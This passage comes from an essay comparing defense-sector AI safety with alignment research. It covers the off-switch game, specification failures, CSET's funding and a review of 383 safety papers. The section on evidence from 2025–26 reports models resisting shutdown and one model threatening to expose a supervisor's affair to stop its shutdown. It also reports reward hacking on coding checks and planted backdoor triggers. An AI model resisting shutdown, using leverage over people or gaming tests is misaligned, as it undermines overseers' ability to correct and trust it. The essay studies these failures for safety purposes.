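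Later defense writing is a rough test of Sharkey's hopes, though nothing suggests that he influenced it. Lewis wrote about accidents and left the risks of general AI to a separate discussion. Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* covered accidents caused by wrong objectives but did not discuss general AI. The word "accident" made it easier to talk to officials about safety, but it did not get them to discuss the largest accidents.

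Another commenter had warned that if governments began to fund "AI safety", university departments might relabel their existing work to get the money, as chemists had once done with nanotechnology. The commenter asked what a student taking a class in AI safety should expect: "Robot mishaps or the alignment problem?" At the Pentagon in 2019, a class with that name would have covered robot mishaps.

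A later forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, rejects both accident and misuse as categories. It argues that most of the existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change, and arises when competing teams convince themselves to cut corners. Arnold and Toner's warning about competitive pressure is similar, and applies to armed forces as much as to companies.

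### Stopping a system that might resist

The "governable" principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior. Alignment researchers also wanted people to be able to stop a machine, but they asked whether the machine would resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes what Nate Soares and colleagues required in 2015 of a system that would let people stop it. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair a broken off switch, and stay correctable as it changes. A guard boat might pass a dockside test of its off switch but still have learned to stay where the operator's radio signal is weak and a shutdown command might not reach it.

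A machine can behave like this without a survival instinct. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a simple model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

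Suppose a guard boat is 90 percent sure that an approaching craft is an attacker. Stopping an attacker is worth 10 to the commander, sinking a fishing boat is worth −50, and doing nothing is worth 0. Then

fire at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4;

ask an operator who never errs: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The boat does better by asking, because the operator will stop it only when firing would be a mistake. Now suppose that the operator makes the right decision with probability r, whichever kind of craft it is. Asking is then worth

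9r − 5(1 − r) = 14r − 5,

which is more than 4 only if r is above about 0.64. With a less dependable operator, the boat serves the commander better, by its own estimate, if it ignores the operator. If it is certain that the craft is an attacker, firing is worth 10 and asking is worth 10r, so even a slightly fallible operator gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about their objectives. They did not think a machine should always defer. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks their model more rigorously and starts from the same problem, that a machine too sure of what people want has less reason to defer to them.

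This is troubling for air defense and similar work, because Hawley doubted that people could reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. In the model, poor supervision lets errors through and also weakens the machine's incentive to accept supervision. The boat with the bad objective is a worse case because it has no uncertainty about its reward, so an operator's veto would only lower its score.

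Defense engineers can wire a boat's cut-off so that the software cannot affect it. This is harder to do with software that runs on many computers and can change its own settings.

The Defense Innovation Board considered resistance when it drafted the principle, but the adopted text does not mention it. According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, Shanahan said most of the differences from the Board's wording came from lawyers, so the Department may never have judged on technical grounds that its systems would not resist.

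### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Before 2023, the evidence that AI systems might resist shutdown came mostly from theory and simple simulations. Researchers have since tested commercial models. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

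Thorstad considers a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive. They gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems, and each model ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

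Instructions to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the researchers explained that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Telling the models that they were being shut down so a better system could replace them also worked.

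Thorstad warns against reading too much into this. The study involved one harmless task, the problem lay largely with one model, and clearer instructions mostly solved it. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but finds little support for the prediction that future systems will do so when it would cause an existential catastrophe. He adds that many goals, including concern for human welfare, would give a machine reasons to avoid such a catastrophe.

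His caution is justified on the question of catastrophe, but the weaker finding already matters for the defense sense of safety. The models kept working because they had a task, with no broken part, unfamiliar sensor data or enemy involved. Soldiers often give hurried or ambiguous orders, so a shutdown that depends on careful wording is a poor safeguard for a weapon.

Tests have also become harder to trust. By 2025, AI developers were reporting reward hacking in ordinary commercial use, with coding models sometimes making a program pass its checks without doing the work. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, though this does not prove that they would behave worse elsewhere. Reese and colleagues described models with hidden triggers whose bad behavior survived safety training, but researchers had planted that behavior deliberately, so those cases do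 not show how often it arises by itself.

The defense sense therefore left out real problems. Some products that the Department wants to adopt within a month of their release now competently pursue the wrong objective, and test results can mislead for reasons unrelated to sunlight or an enemy. The evidence does not establish that such failures will be catastrophic.

### The failures then occurring

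Defense analysts had good reasons for their priorities between 2018 and 2022. Lewis could cite aircraft that had been shot down and a ship that had been struck. Arnold and Toner's list of AI accidents that had happened by 2021 included crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and a hospital algorithm biased against patients of color. These were mainly failures of accuracy, training data and supervision, which the defense vocabulary describes well. The one clear exception on the list was social media algorithms, which had spread disturbing material while doing what their owners had built them to do, so a wrong objective had already caused harm on a large scale.

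Safety engineering could also be stricter than alignment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that changed thresholds for AI risk have weakened long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as unsafe for critical uses. An engineer who applied those principles could refuse to arm the guard boats because nobody could show when they would fire, without needing a theory of the software's goals.

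### What should count as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety. One restricts the field to catastrophic harm from future systems, or at least puts such harm first. Another treats it as a branch of safety engineering that uses the discipline's methods to identify hazards and to analyse and manage risks. The defense sense is close to the second definition, and the alignment sense is often close to the first.

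They reject both definitions as too narrow. Research on robustness and interpretability mostly uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones, so a definition based on catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude much of it. An engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines have reasons to seek power, and proposals for licensing powerful models. They add that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, which is slightly overstated. The Mars lander's software met its requirements exactly and destroyed the spacecraft, which is a fair analogue of a bad objective, though older engineering has no obvious counterpart to a component that resists correction.

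Their own definition of AI safety research is research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on any of the four failures at the port would qualify, and funders would choose between projects by how much harm each could prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this would reduce harm more effectively than any narrower rule. That is almost true by definition if people can judge the merits of very different projects, but they often cannot. An agency could spend its whole budget on glare and truthfully report that it was funding AI safety, much as the forum commenter had feared. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risks would still come first wherever it prevented more harm, though they suspect that it usually would not.

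Their definition also differs from defense practice in ways that have little to do with alignment. They think AI companies should not have separate teams for ethics and safety, whereas Lewis wanted the Pentagon to distinguish the two more clearly. They also count state warfare among the harms that AI safety research should address. If a guard boat sank only the attackers its commander meant it to sink, the sinking would not be a mishap under the 2012 standard, and an alignment researcher would find no misaligned goal. But a project to reduce deaths in such a war could still count as AI safety under their definition.

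## Problems, people and documents the two communities shared

Some researchers worked on both kinds of safety before there was an agreed definition that covered both. One was Englander, a mathematician who studied AI risk at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the military. He also wrote about existential risk on the Effective Altruism Forum. In about 2021 he and a colleague, I-Jeng Wang, drafted a survey of "AI safety and assurance" for the university's Institute for Assured Autonomy. They completed an overview and one chapter, on specification, and left only headings for the other chapters.

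### The Johns Hopkins draft

Wang and Englander counted four groups working on overlapping problems: computer scientists, systems and safety engineers, specialists in ethics and policy, and people worried about global catastrophe from very advanced AI. At first these groups were only vaguely aware of one another's work, but by 2021 they were holding joint conferences. The draft was an attempt to put all four groups' problems on one list.

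Designers of older systems could work with experts in the field to anticipate almost everything that might go wrong. They designed around those dangers, tested the result, and restricted where people could use the system if a problem remained. This method suits an aircraft's autopilot, which deals only with runways and open air, but nobody can list all the hazards a self-driving car will meet in a busy city. Modern learning algorithms also search so many possible solutions that they often find one their designers never imagined. Testers therefore cannot reliably anticipate failures, and alignment researchers expect a capable system to exploit any gap in its objective for the same reason.

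Wang and Englander listed specification as a current engineering challenge, alongside robustness, interpretability, security, human–machine interaction, testing and governance. They covered "longer-term concerns" in a short passage at the end of the list. Very advanced AI, they wrote, would make all the other challenges harder and mistakes more costly. Specifying its goals might mean encoding all human preferences, "a nearly impossible task", which they identified in a footnote as the alignment problem. Control would become critical if systems could "outsmart" their designers. They also mentioned theoretical work on agents that have to reason about themselves, and on "mesa-optimization", in which a trained system develops an optimisation process of its own.

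The boundary is less clear than this arrangement implies. The list includes specification, the challenge of making a system behave as its operator intends, which is what most researchers mean by alignment. The same problem therefore appears twice, and only the system's capability differs.

The chapter on specification, which Englander wrote alone, discusses present and future problems without separating them. One present example is a Google image program that labeled some black people as gorillas in 2015. He attributed the error partly to the program's objective. The designers had asked for high average accuracy across all categories, so a mistake about a person counted no more than a mistake about a chair. He treated what most people would call bias as a failure to specify what the designers wanted.

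The usual remedy for a bad objective is to test the system, find the conditions in which it is safe and use it only in those conditions. Englander considered this inadequate for many modern systems and described methods that infer an objective from what people do or choose. Most of these methods assume that people know what they want and act accordingly, which he doubted. For example, a guard boat that learned from recordings of sailors might treat their panic as a preference. He ended by discussing systems that deliberately fool their operators or resist correction, and called research on specifying the goals of very advanced AI "still in its infancy".

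### Presenting the case to engineers

In *On presenting the case for AI risk*, Englander (2022) described how he presented AI risk to engineers, many of whom worked on military, space or public health systems. He began with the faults of current AI and added only at the end that the same faults could be catastrophic in more powerful systems. He could recall almost no objections. Some listeners reached this conclusion before he stated it, and usually rejected the reasons he offered not to worry. He met resistance mainly when he started with the distant future, or when his listeners already associated the subject with effective altruism or science fiction.

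He explained this by saying that these engineers already knew nobody would deploy their systems unless they were extremely reliable. Colleagues had often told him that the US military was very averse to deploying unsafe systems. His explanation was reasonable in 2022, but it fits less well with Hegseth's 2026 order to remove obstacles to rapid fielding.

The evidence is anecdotal, as Englander acknowledged, and people can easily agree in conversation without acting on it. One commenter had also found that most people accepted the argument, but had seen none of them act differently unless they were already effective altruists. Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects. Another commenter feared that a company might set up a team to deal with a small, familiar problem and then feel entitled to take larger risks elsewhere.

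Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups cooperate while each interprets it differently. Englander used the word in this way, but his slides *Potential Risks From Advanced AI*, posted in April 2022, put "AI safety for current systems" and "AI safety for future systems" under separate headings.

Englander was also unsure whether helping defense engineers would make the world safer. In June 2021 he had asked forum readers about the pros and cons of working on near-term safety and assurance. He thought the most plausible benefit was that such work would encourage industry, government and universities to build tools and institutions they would later need. Unreliability was keeping AI out of many valuable uses, including military ones, and his main worry was that better assurance would remove that barrier, attract more money to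 AI and perhaps bring dangerous systems sooner. Partial success might be worse, since it could persuade governments to deploy systems that later proved unsafe. The engineers he spoke to wanted assurance because it would get their systems deployed, which was the outcome he worried about.

### Weapons engineers and the missing specification

Kroll and Berzins, two computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School, approached the specification problem from weapons safety. They wrote *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) for the Navy's aviation engineers, who have to apply the Department's safety standard. Berzins had already criticised the standard's formula for risk.

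Engineers who write ordinary software start from a specification, which may state what output the program should give for each input or what rules it should follow. Verification and validation depend on this document. In machine learning, instead of writing one, engineers choose data and a training objective, and the program's behavior follows from both. Kroll and Berzins described the specifications of AI systems as "often implicit" and asked, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

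One of their examples is a program that searches pictures of the sea for periscopes. Suppose engineers train it on 100,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a periscope, and ask it to be right as often as possible. A program that always answers "empty sea" would be right in

99,900 / 100,000 = 99.9 percent

of cases. It would score almost perfectly on its objective and never find a submarine. An alignment researcher would call this a badly specified objective, and Englander had explained Google's error in much the same way. Kroll and Berzins treated it as a problem of measurement, because the average hides poor performance on rare cases. Their remedy was to break the results down by group, which requires someone who knows which groups matter. For the periscope program, a tester would report separately how many periscopes it had found.

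This is a problem for the 2012 safety standard, which relies on analysing the requirements and code of the most dangerous software. Engineers can learn very little from a neural network's code about when the network will report a periscope. They would also have to examine the choice of data and objective, because these largely take the place of a written requirement.

A program can also change the data that engineers use to judge it. Kroll and Berzins imagined software that recommends maintenance for a complicated engine. Technicians follow its advice, and their work becomes data for the next version, which recommends the same maintenance because technicians usually do it before an engine is fixed. Less maintenance might work equally well, but nobody tries it. The evidence for the software can seem to grow while its recommendations get further from what the Navy wants, which is a reliable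 engine at a reasonable cost.

The two fields preferred different remedies. Many alignment researchers wanted machines to learn what people want. Kroll and Berzins discussed limiting what a machine can do, so that engineers could show that anything it learned to do within those limits would be safe. For example, a mechanical stop could keep a guard boat's gun from pointing at the ferry lane, whatever the software had learned. The stop is much easier to check than the software's objective, but it protects only the ferry lane. Kroll and Berzins warned that even strong guarantees of this kind depend on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

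Kroll and Berzins defined assurance as a skeptical expert's belief that a system will have the desired properties under stated conditions. A good record may not be enough to convince such an expert. For example, hospitals have used machine learning to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but tools that worked well in one hospital did worse in another, or became less useful as staff and habits changed. In war, an enemy will try to create conditions for which engineers have no evidence. Kroll and Berzins therefore wanted systems to check their own assumptions while running and to alert people when one failed.

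### *Technology Roulette*

The national security establishment also discussed losing control of AI. Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, published *Technology Roulette* with the Center for a New American Security in 2018. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security".

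Danzig pointed out that military superiority, which is meant to deter attacks, does not prevent accidents, because deterrence only works on people who are deciding whether to do harm. New technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are complex and opaque and interact in new ways, so he expected them to produce accidents, unforeseen effects and opportunities for sabotage, as nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks had done. Winning a technological race could leave the United States in more danger of an accident than before, because other countries copy American inventions and may spend less on safety.

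Danzig did not think anyone could estimate these risks reliably, which implies that the safety standard's grid could not be reliably filled in. He also doubted that keeping a person in the decision would be enough, since that person depends on machines for information and may have little time to act. Kroll and Berzins later supported this doubt with research in which people rated machines' advice as worse than other people's, regardless of its actual quality, but followed the machines' advice more often. Danzig wanted military planners to prepare for accidents and to discuss common dangers with adversaries as well as allies.

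Danzig used "loss of control" to mean that governments would be unable to prevent or contain the effects of what they had built. Alignment researchers often use the phrase for a machine that escapes human correction. Danzig's definition is easier to defend because it requires no assumption about a machine's goals, and it would cover a laboratory that accidentally releases a virus. For the same reason, it offers little help in designing a system that will accept correction. It does provide a reply to the common argument that the United States should rush to deploy new weapons to avoid falling behind. Deploying a weapon first may still increase the danger to the United States, even if no enemy ever attacks.

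### CSET's founders and its funder

The clearest connection between the two communities was financial. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a leading funder of alignment research. It also gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up CSET in January 2019, and two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

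Open Philanthropy made the first grant under its program on risks from advanced AI. It reasoned that governments would become more involved as AI grew more powerful, and that their decisions could increase or reduce the risks. It therefore saw good advice to policymakers as one of the most promising ways to make advanced AI safer. CSET was to begin with the connection between AI and security, on which officials already wanted advice.

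Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had worked in both communities. He published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007 and later worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, until 2018. While at CSET he was also a member of NSCAI, the commission that made "justified confidence" a common phrase. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021. People with these backgrounds knew the alignment literature well, which helps to explain why CSET taught policymakers about specification when most defense writers did not.

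Critics thought such funding gave one school of thought too much influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for a network of AI advisers in Washington, including fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose director had previously worked at CSET. Some researchers told Politico that the network drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and toward speculative catastrophes. They also feared that some in the network favored strict licensing of AI, which would protect the leading companies from competition. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowships did not exist to promote a particular policy.

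CSET's main publications on AI safety between 2021 and 2022 dealt with accidents, testing and interpretability, and hardly mentioned general AI. This record gives little support to the charge that its funder turned it toward the risk of human extinction. Its best-known influence was on export policy. CSET's analysis contributed to American controls on exports of semiconductor technology to China, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Toner. Toner also wanted people to discuss AI safety in more practical and nuanced terms.

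Open Philanthropy could still affect the debate without dictating anyone's conclusions. Few organisations could afford to hire dozens of analysts to study AI and security, and the foundation chose which one to fund. When Toner and Acharya measured how much AI research concerned safety, they took their categories from three documents, one of which was Open Philanthropy's list of research topics. So the foundation had helped define the field that its grantee was measuring. This influence was modest, and the other two documents came from outside researchers, but an official who read the resulting figure could easily have missed it.

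### What 383 papers were about

If near-term and long-term safety were separate fields, their research papers should be easy to tell apart. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the mainly peer-reviewed literature up to 1 November 2023. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with words for some stage of a system's life, such as design or operation. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or were too specific to one application to offer wider lessons, which left 383.

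They read these papers and sorted them by the risks they addressed, using eight types that built on DeepMind's categories. The counts add up to 475, with some papers counted under more than one type.

| Type of risk | Count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Wrongly labeled training data, corrupted images |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Models nobody can interpret, breaches of privacy |
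| System misspecification | 66 | Mistaken requirements, poor modeling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Goals that conflict with people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Systems that break safety limits while learning |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | Altered inputs, poisoned data, hidden triggers |
| Non-stationary distributions | 47 | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behavior | 20 | Systems that resist correction or tamper with their rewards |

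The work most closely associated with existential risk is in the last and smallest group, but other groups also include alignment research. "Lack of control enforcement" covers conflicts between a system's goals and people's preferences, as well as studies of whether a system is safe in its wider setting, a traditional concern of safety engineers. "System misspecification" includes mistakes in working out what users require, the problem Kroll and Berzins started from. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that dividing the field into near-term and long-term problems may oversimplify it, since researchers use the same ideas and methods for both.

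The review's figures are weaker evidence about how the two communities divided their efforts. A search for "robust" finds much ordinary statistical work on noisy data, which partly explains the size of the largest group. The review left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed and all discussion on internet forums, where alignment researchers published much of their work. It also left out studies tied to a single application, which would exclude many tests of particular weapons. These exclusions removed much of each community's most distinctive work and may have made the overlap look larger than it was. Only 7 of the 383 papers were mainly about testing systems in the real world, although defense testers regarded such trials as essential.

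Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, used the review to argue that AI safety should be treated as the latest branch of safety engineering, following aviation, nuclear power and medicine. By her account, a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. She considered the objection that remedies for present systems will not work on a superintelligent one, and replied that safety engineering has always advanced in steps, and that simple aircraft inspections developed into strict rules over decades as people learned from failures.

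This reply depends on people having the chance to learn from failures. A commenter on Englander's post raised the same issue in 2022 by asking how AI failures could kill everyone "rather than getting fixed along the way". Inspectors improved aircraft by studying crashes, but the missile engineers who developed system safety could not wait for a nuclear accident to study. Both cases belong to the tradition that Kasirzadeh wants AI safety to join, so joining it would not settle whether very capable AI is more like aircraft or missiles in this respect.
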